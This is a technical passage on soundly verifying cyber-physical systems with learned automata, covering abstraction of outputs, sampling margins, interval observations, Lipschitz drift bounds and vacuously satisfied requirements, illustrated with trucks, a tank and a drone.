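Leaving out impossible traces would make the test useless. If each input symbol has one fixed value and the system is deterministic, the input word determines every output, so no two traces of the system share an abstract trace and every property passes the test. But marking the abstract traces correctly would require knowing the real-valued outputs, which the automaton doesn't contain.

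Most requirements can be checked without comparing whole traces, because they consist of inequalities, such as d ≥ 0.43 for a distance d, joined by operators such as "always" and "until". If the output thresholds come from the requirement's formula, each inequality is either true for all the values an output symbol represents or false for all of them. The automaton can then express every requirement built from those inequalities at the moments when the mapper reads the output. If the automaton covers the system's behaviour, the inclusion theorem guarantees that any such requirement that holds in the automaton also holds in the system at those moments.

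### A safe substitute

If a property fails the test, one can instead check a stricter property that accepts an abstract trace only if every concrete trace it represents is safe. This check is sound, since it never accepts an unsafe concrete trace. The least strict such property accepts every abstract trace that meets the condition, because any other abstract trace represents at least one unsafe concrete trace.

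The substitute may reject safe systems. For "the level never falls", it rejects *not full, not full*, because the level could have dropped from 0.5 to 0.25, and it also rejects *full, full*. It accepts *not full, full*, where the level must have risen. The substitute therefore rejects the tank after two or three steps, although the tank's level never falls.

Going through all the concrete traces is impossible in practice, so Peper and colleagues translate the formula piece by piece. They first rewrite it so that "not" appears only directly in front of inequalities. Then they replace each inequality p with "p must hold", which is true for a symbol if p holds for every value the symbol covers, and each "not p" with "p cannot hold", which is true if p holds for none of those values. "And", "or", "always", "eventually", "until" and "next" stay as they are.

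The translation is sound because each new statement is true only when the original is, and making part of such a formula true in more situations can never make the whole formula false. So if the translated formula holds, the original holds too.

However, this method can be stricter than the best substitute. For example, the statement "the distance is below 0.5 m or at least 0.5 m" is always true. But if a symbol covers distances from 0.43 to 0.6 m, neither condition holds for every distance in that range, so the translated statement is false.

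Strict inequalities can also exclude more points than expected, because a grid cell fails the condition if any point in it does. The unicycle that Peper and colleagues tested must stay within 0 < y₁ < 50 and more than 5 units from an obstacle until it comes within 8 units of its goal. The outermost grid cells contain points with y₁ = 0, so these cells fail entirely, although only their edge violates the condition. Every cell that the circle around the obstacle cuts through also fails.

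This is one reason the model checker could verify only about 22% of the unicycle's truly safe cells with boxes or polytopes, compared with 93% to 94% for a two-dimensional linear system. Spurious transitions are another reason, and Peper and colleagues don't measure the two effects separately.

The reverse of the substitute helps find faults. If every concrete trace behind an abstract trace violates the property, and the system can produce that abstract trace, then the system certainly violates the property. If only some of those concrete traces violate it, the abstract trace remains undecided.

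### Applying the test to the trucks

The mapper that Aichernig and colleagues used for their two trucks has the output symbols *reverse*, *crash* and six further distance ranges, and the first two latch. The test gives these results:

| Requirement | Expressible? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The distance is never below 0.43 m at a reading, up to the leader's first reversal | yes | 0.43 m is the upper limit of *crash* |
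| The distance is never below a limit that lies inside one of the ranges | no | distances on both sides of the limit share a symbol |
| The trucks never collide at more than 0.5 m/s | no | the symbols leave out the follower's speed |
| After a crash, the follower stops within two seconds | no | every later symbol is *crash* |

The property in the first row is restricted because the mapper checks the leader's speed before the distance. If the leader is backing up, the symbol is *reverse*, even if the trucks touch. The result therefore does not show that the trucks never collide.

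Suppose the limit is 0.5 m and one range runs from 0.43 to 0.6 m. The safe substitute then requires the distance to stay at or above 0.6 m, so a follower that never comes closer than 0.55 m fails even though it respects the limit. Adding a boundary at 0.5 m would solve this.

Adding distance boundaries would not make the impact speed expressible. The test driver measures the follower's speed, but the mapper discards it and uses only the sign of the leader's speed. Low-speed and high-speed collisions can therefore produce the same symbols. The only safe substitute for a property about impact speed is one that forbids all crashes.

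Latching can also cause a false assurance. After the first *crash* reading, the repeated symbol means only that a crash has happened. The trucks may have moved apart again, so a reader could wrongly conclude that they stay within 0.43 m of each other after a collision.

Requirements in seconds also need care, because each step in temporal logic is one input, and a truck input lasts either 0.5 or 2 seconds. Four steps can therefore take from 2 to 8 seconds. A formula can still express a deadline in seconds at the readings, but it has to add up the step durations, which are known from the input symbols, instead of counting steps.

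### What happens between readings

All these results apply only to the moments when the mapper reads the output, which for the trucks are 0.5 seconds apart, or 2 seconds for *const-long*. If the distance is 0.6 m at two consecutive readings but dips to 0.35 m in between, the trucks have collided but the automaton shows no crash.

A margin can rule this out. Suppose the distance never changes faster than v, whether the trucks are approaching or separating, and the readings are Δ seconds apart. Every moment is then at most Δ/2 away from the nearer reading, and in that time the distance can change by at most vΔ/2. Therefore:

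**If every reading is at least d + vΔ/2, the distance never falls below d between readings.**

A smaller margin would not be enough, because the trucks could approach at speed v for half the interval and separate at speed v for the other half, which produces a dip of exactly vΔ/2. If only the closing speed is limited, the trucks can separate arbitrarily fast, so the later reading no longer restricts the dip and the margin doubles to vΔ.

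To guarantee 0.43 m at all times, the readings must stay above these values:

| Time between readings | Margin for v = 0.5 m/s | Margin for v = 1 m/s | Required reading for v = 1 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 s | 0.0625 m | 0.125 m | 0.555 m |
| 0.5 s | 0.125 m | 0.25 m | 0.68 m |
| 2 s | 0.5 m | 1 m | 1.43 m |

For *const-long*, the margin at 1 m/s is more than twice the length of a truck. Aichernig and colleagues already recorded the variables every 0.25 seconds, so if the mapper based its symbol on the shortest distance recorded during each input, the margin would be only 0.125 m for every input.

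A neural simulator that works in fixed time steps has no behaviour between them, so a mapper that reads every step misses nothing the simulator does. Conclusions about the simulated physical system still need the margin. The speed limit v must also come from the physical system, because a network can make objects, such as the ball in Pong, jump.

### Four observations per interval

Another approach is to describe what happens during each interval instead of at a single moment. Pruekprasert and Eberhart (2025), in *AP-observation Automata for Abstraction-based Verification of Continuous-time Systems (Extended Version)*, use four observations for each basic statement, such as "the distance is at least 0.43 m":

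| Observation | Meaning |
|---|---|
| A | the statement holds at all times in the interval |
| Z | it holds at the start (time zero) but stops holding before the end |
| E | it doesn't hold at the start but holds at the end |
| N | it holds at no time |

The end of one interval is the start of the next, so only A or Z can follow A or E, and only E or N can follow Z or N.

These observations assume that at most one statement changes its truth value within an interval, and that it changes at most once. With k statements, this leaves (k + 1)·2ᵏ combinations, which is 4 for one statement and 32 for three.

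If we assume that at most one statement changes between readings, we can tell which change happened first. Suppose the trucks must stay at least 0.43 m apart until the leader stops. At one reading the leader is moving and the distance is safe, and at the next the leader has stopped and the distance is 0.4 m. We can't tell from ordinary readings whether the trucks came too close before or after the leader stopped. Under the assumption, this ambiguity can't arise, because the two changes can't occur in the same interval.

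Pruekprasert and Eberhart show how to guarantee this if the system's speed is limited and the boundaries of different statements are some distance apart. The interval must be too short for the system to travel from one boundary to another. In their example, a surveillance drone flies at up to 4.1 m/s and the intervals last one second. The boundaries of two of the zones are 4.11 m apart, so the drone cannot travel from one to the other within an interval.

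This guarantee does not hold for the trucks. The drone's zones all lie in the same plane, but the boundaries "distance = 0.43 m" and "leader's speed = 0" concern different variables. They cross where the leader has just stopped and the distance is exactly 0.43 m, so no interval is short enough to guarantee this. Most requirements that combine two variables have the same problem.

The ban on changing twice excludes the same kind of dip that the margin has to cover. Shortening the interval doesn't guarantee that a system obeys the ban, because the system can cross a boundary and return in an arbitrarily short time. Pruekprasert and Eberhart suggest proving that it does with a barrier function, a mathematical certificate that the system cannot return within the interval to the region it has just left. Without the ban, they would need two more observations, one for statements that hold at both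 ends of the interval but not throughout and one for statements that hold only somewhere in the middle, and it is then unclear how to translate formulas soundly.

The drone's model comes from known equations rather than from learning. A grid of one-metre cells gives it 1,089 states, and extra transitions account for disturbances in speed and direction. The requirement is checked by solving a game in which an opponent chooses the disturbances. If the other player can always win, every flight meets the requirement. Otherwise, the result is inconclusive, because the grid does not record the drone's exact position.

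Each of the nine requirements took between 1.3 and 89 seconds. The number of combinations to check grows exponentially with the length of the formula, and a requirement with ten parts has 4¹⁰, or about a million.

A mapper for automata learning could use the same observations as output symbols if it takes several readings per input. It could also have a fifth symbol for intervals in which a statement changes more than once. Its appearance would show that the system violates the ban on double changes.

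### Inputs that nobody tried

Suppose the tank's only inputs are 0 and 0.3, and the level must never be in the band from 1.0 up to 1.1. Thresholds at 1.0 and 1.1 make this requirement expressible. The learner finds a correct automaton with five states, for the levels 0, 0.3, 0.6, 0.9 and "1.1 or more". The fourth pour takes the level from 0.9 to 1.2, so the model checker correctly reports that the tank never enters the band.

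However, four pours of 0.25 bring the level to exactly 1.0, so the verdict holds only for the chosen inputs. Finer output symbols and more tests with 0 and 0.3 would not reveal the problem.

Tools that search for violations without learning an automaton also simplify their inputs, but usually less drastically. According to *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026), they often describe an input signal by its values at evenly spaced times, joined by straight lines. In one example for an automatic transmission, seven throttle values and three brake values describe a whole drive. Each value can be any real number in its range, so such a tool could find the four pours of 0.25. In the experiments of *Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Robustness-Guided Black-Box Checking*, the conventional tool Breach could choose real values at 30 points in time, while the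 learner had four fixed combinations of throttle and brake.

If the system reacts smoothly to its inputs, one can calculate how far untested inputs might lead it astray. Let xₙ be the state after n steps in a run with the chosen inputs, and let x′ₙ be the state in a run whose inputs differ from these by at most ε. Both runs start in the same state. Suppose that one step multiplies an existing difference between states by at most L, and that a difference between inputs adds at most K times its size. The difference eₙ = |xₙ − x′ₙ| then satisfies

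eₙ₊₁ ≤ L·eₙ + Kε, with e₀ = 0.

Applying this repeatedly gives eₙ ≤ Kε(1 + L + L² + … + Lⁿ⁻¹), which is a geometric series:

**eₙ ≤ Kε(Lⁿ − 1)/(L − 1) if L ≠ 1, and eₙ ≤ nKε if L = 1.**

L and K are called Lipschitz constants. The size of L makes a large difference:

| Steps | L = 0.9 | L = 1 | L = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.1 Kε | 5 Kε | 6.1 Kε |
| 10 | 6.5 Kε | 10 Kε | 15.9 Kε |
| 20 | 8.8 Kε | 20 Kε | 57.3 Kε |
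| 50 | 9.9 Kε | 50 Kε | 1,164 Kε |

If L is below 1, old differences gradually shrink, and the drift never exceeds Kε/(1 − L). If L is above 1, the drift grows exponentially, as in Kolen's recurrent network.

For the tank, L = K = 1. An input of 0.25 differs from 0.3 by 0.05, so four steps can cause a drift of 0.2, which is the difference between 1.2 and 1.0. The verdict about the band extends to all inputs within ε of 0 or 0.3 for 20 steps only if ε is below 0.005. Otherwise, three slightly large pours and 17 inputs slightly above 0 could raise the level from 0.9 to 1.0.

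Covering every input between 0 and 1 requires a large input alphabet. If the drift over 20 steps must not exceed 0.05, the input values must be no more than 0.005 apart, so the tank needs 201 input symbols. A system with L = 1.1 and K = 1 would need 574.

The trucks' five accelerations fall far short of this. An acceleration of 1.1 m/s² differs by 0.4 m/s² from the two nearest values, 0.7 and 1.5. That difference changes the leader's speed by 0.2 m/s over half a second, and by up to 4 m/s over 20 inputs. Any safety verdict from that automaton therefore applies only to the accelerations that Aichernig and colleagues chose.

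When the equations are known, L can be derived from them. Peper and colleagues describe how the tool SCOTS uses a bound of this kind to calculate where a whole grid cell can go from the path of its centre. For a neural simulator with known weights, the norms of the weight matrices give a valid L, but it is often far above 1, which makes the bound useless after a few steps. Comparing pairs of runs gives smaller values, but these are only lower limits on L, since an untested pair may diverge faster.

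### Requirements that nothing triggers

Many requirements have the form "whenever α happens, β must follow". If α never happens, the requirement holds automatically and is called vacuously satisfied. For the tank with inputs 0 and 0.3, the automaton places no restriction on pours, so the requirement "whenever the level is between 1.0 and 1.1, the next pour must be 0" holds only because the level never enters that range.

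MELA, the passive learning tool from Ayoughi and colleagues, checks whether α can occur after every positive result. Depending on the temporal logic, it uses the model checker to test either whether α is reachable on some path or whether α is absent from all paths. If α cannot occur, MELA reports "vacuously satisfied" instead of "satisfied".

Such a result may occur because the data lack situations that can occur in reality, or because the system never gets into them. One requirement for the intrusion detector concerns attacks with many flows that arrive while the detector is still in its Safe state. This never happened in the recordings. An expert explained that attacks usually begin with few flows and grow, so the detector has already left Safe by the time there are many.

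The detector must also return to Warning or Tending Warning when an attack stops while it is in Alert. This requirement was vacuously satisfied for both types of attack at every traffic level, so the experiments provide no evidence about this part of recovery. In the simplified machine that Ayoughi and colleagues show, the detector returns from Alert to Warning when an attack weakens to a medium number of flows. An attack that fades gradually would therefore end after the detector has left Alert, but one that stops abruptly might end while the detector is still in Alert.

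If the automaton violates a requirement but the tree of recorded traces doesn't, MELA treats the violation as an error introduced by merging states during learning, and reports the requirement as satisfied or vacuously satisfied. This is reasonable if the recordings are the only data available, but the violation might be real and missing from them. With a neural simulator, replaying the violating inputs is better.

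An active learner tries every input in every state it discovers, so it depends less on what a log contains. It can still miss α if its input values never lead there, as with the tank's band. Reaching α may require adding an input such as 0.25.

Requirements without a trigger, such as "the speed always stays below 120", can be uninformative in a similar way. If the inputs never push the speed above 60, we learn little about the vehicle from the result. Checking a series of lower limits shows how close the tests came to 120. If the automaton violates the limit of 115 but not 120, the inputs at least brought the speed close to the required limit.

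### Designing the alphabet from the property

Most of these problems are easier to avoid than to repair, because if the mapper discards the follower's speed during learning, it can't be recovered afterwards. It therefore helps to write down the safety requirement before choosing any symbols. For example, the trucks might be required to stay at least 0.43 m apart, and never to approach each other at more than 0.5 m/s when they are less than 1 m apart.

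1. **Variables.** List every quantity in the requirement. Here these are the distance and the closing speed, so the mapper must keep the speeds of both trucks. MELA follows the same principle for inputs. With a simulator that produces images, this step also includes finding a way to measure each quantity and estimating the measurement error.
2. **Thresholds.** Take one from each inequality: 0.43 m, 1 m and 0.5 m/s. Four symbols are enough: *crash*, *near and slow*, *near and fast*, and *far*. If *near and fast* latched as well, the automaton could not show whether a crash followed.
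3. **Sampling.** Estimate how fast each quantity can change. At up to 1 m/s, readings every 0.25 seconds require a distance margin of 0.125 m. If both trucks can accelerate and brake at 1.5 m/s², the closing speed can change by 3 m/s every second, so its margin is 0.375 m/s. This would reduce the permitted speed from 0.5 to 0.125 m/s. With readings every 0.05 seconds, the margins shrink to 0.025 m and 0.075 m/s.
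4. **Inputs.** Decide which inputs the result should cover. Either limit the claim to the chosen values and name them, or calculate the drift for values in between. Then check that the trucks can actually get within 1 m of each other, since otherwise the speed requirement holds vacuously.
5. **Margins.** Add up the margins for sampling, inputs and measurement errors, and move the thresholds accordingly. If the claim covers only the chosen accelerations and the measurements are exact, the new thresholds are 0.455 m, 1.025 m and 0.425 m/s.

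The margins depend on the sampling and the inputs, so they are set last, but learning can't start without the final thresholds. The original thresholds are also worth keeping, because a run is safe if every reading meets the stricter final thresholds, unsafe if any reading breaks the original ones, and undecided otherwise.

If too many runs are undecided, taking readings more often or spacing the inputs more closely will help, but adding output thresholds will not, because it doesn't shrink any of the margins.
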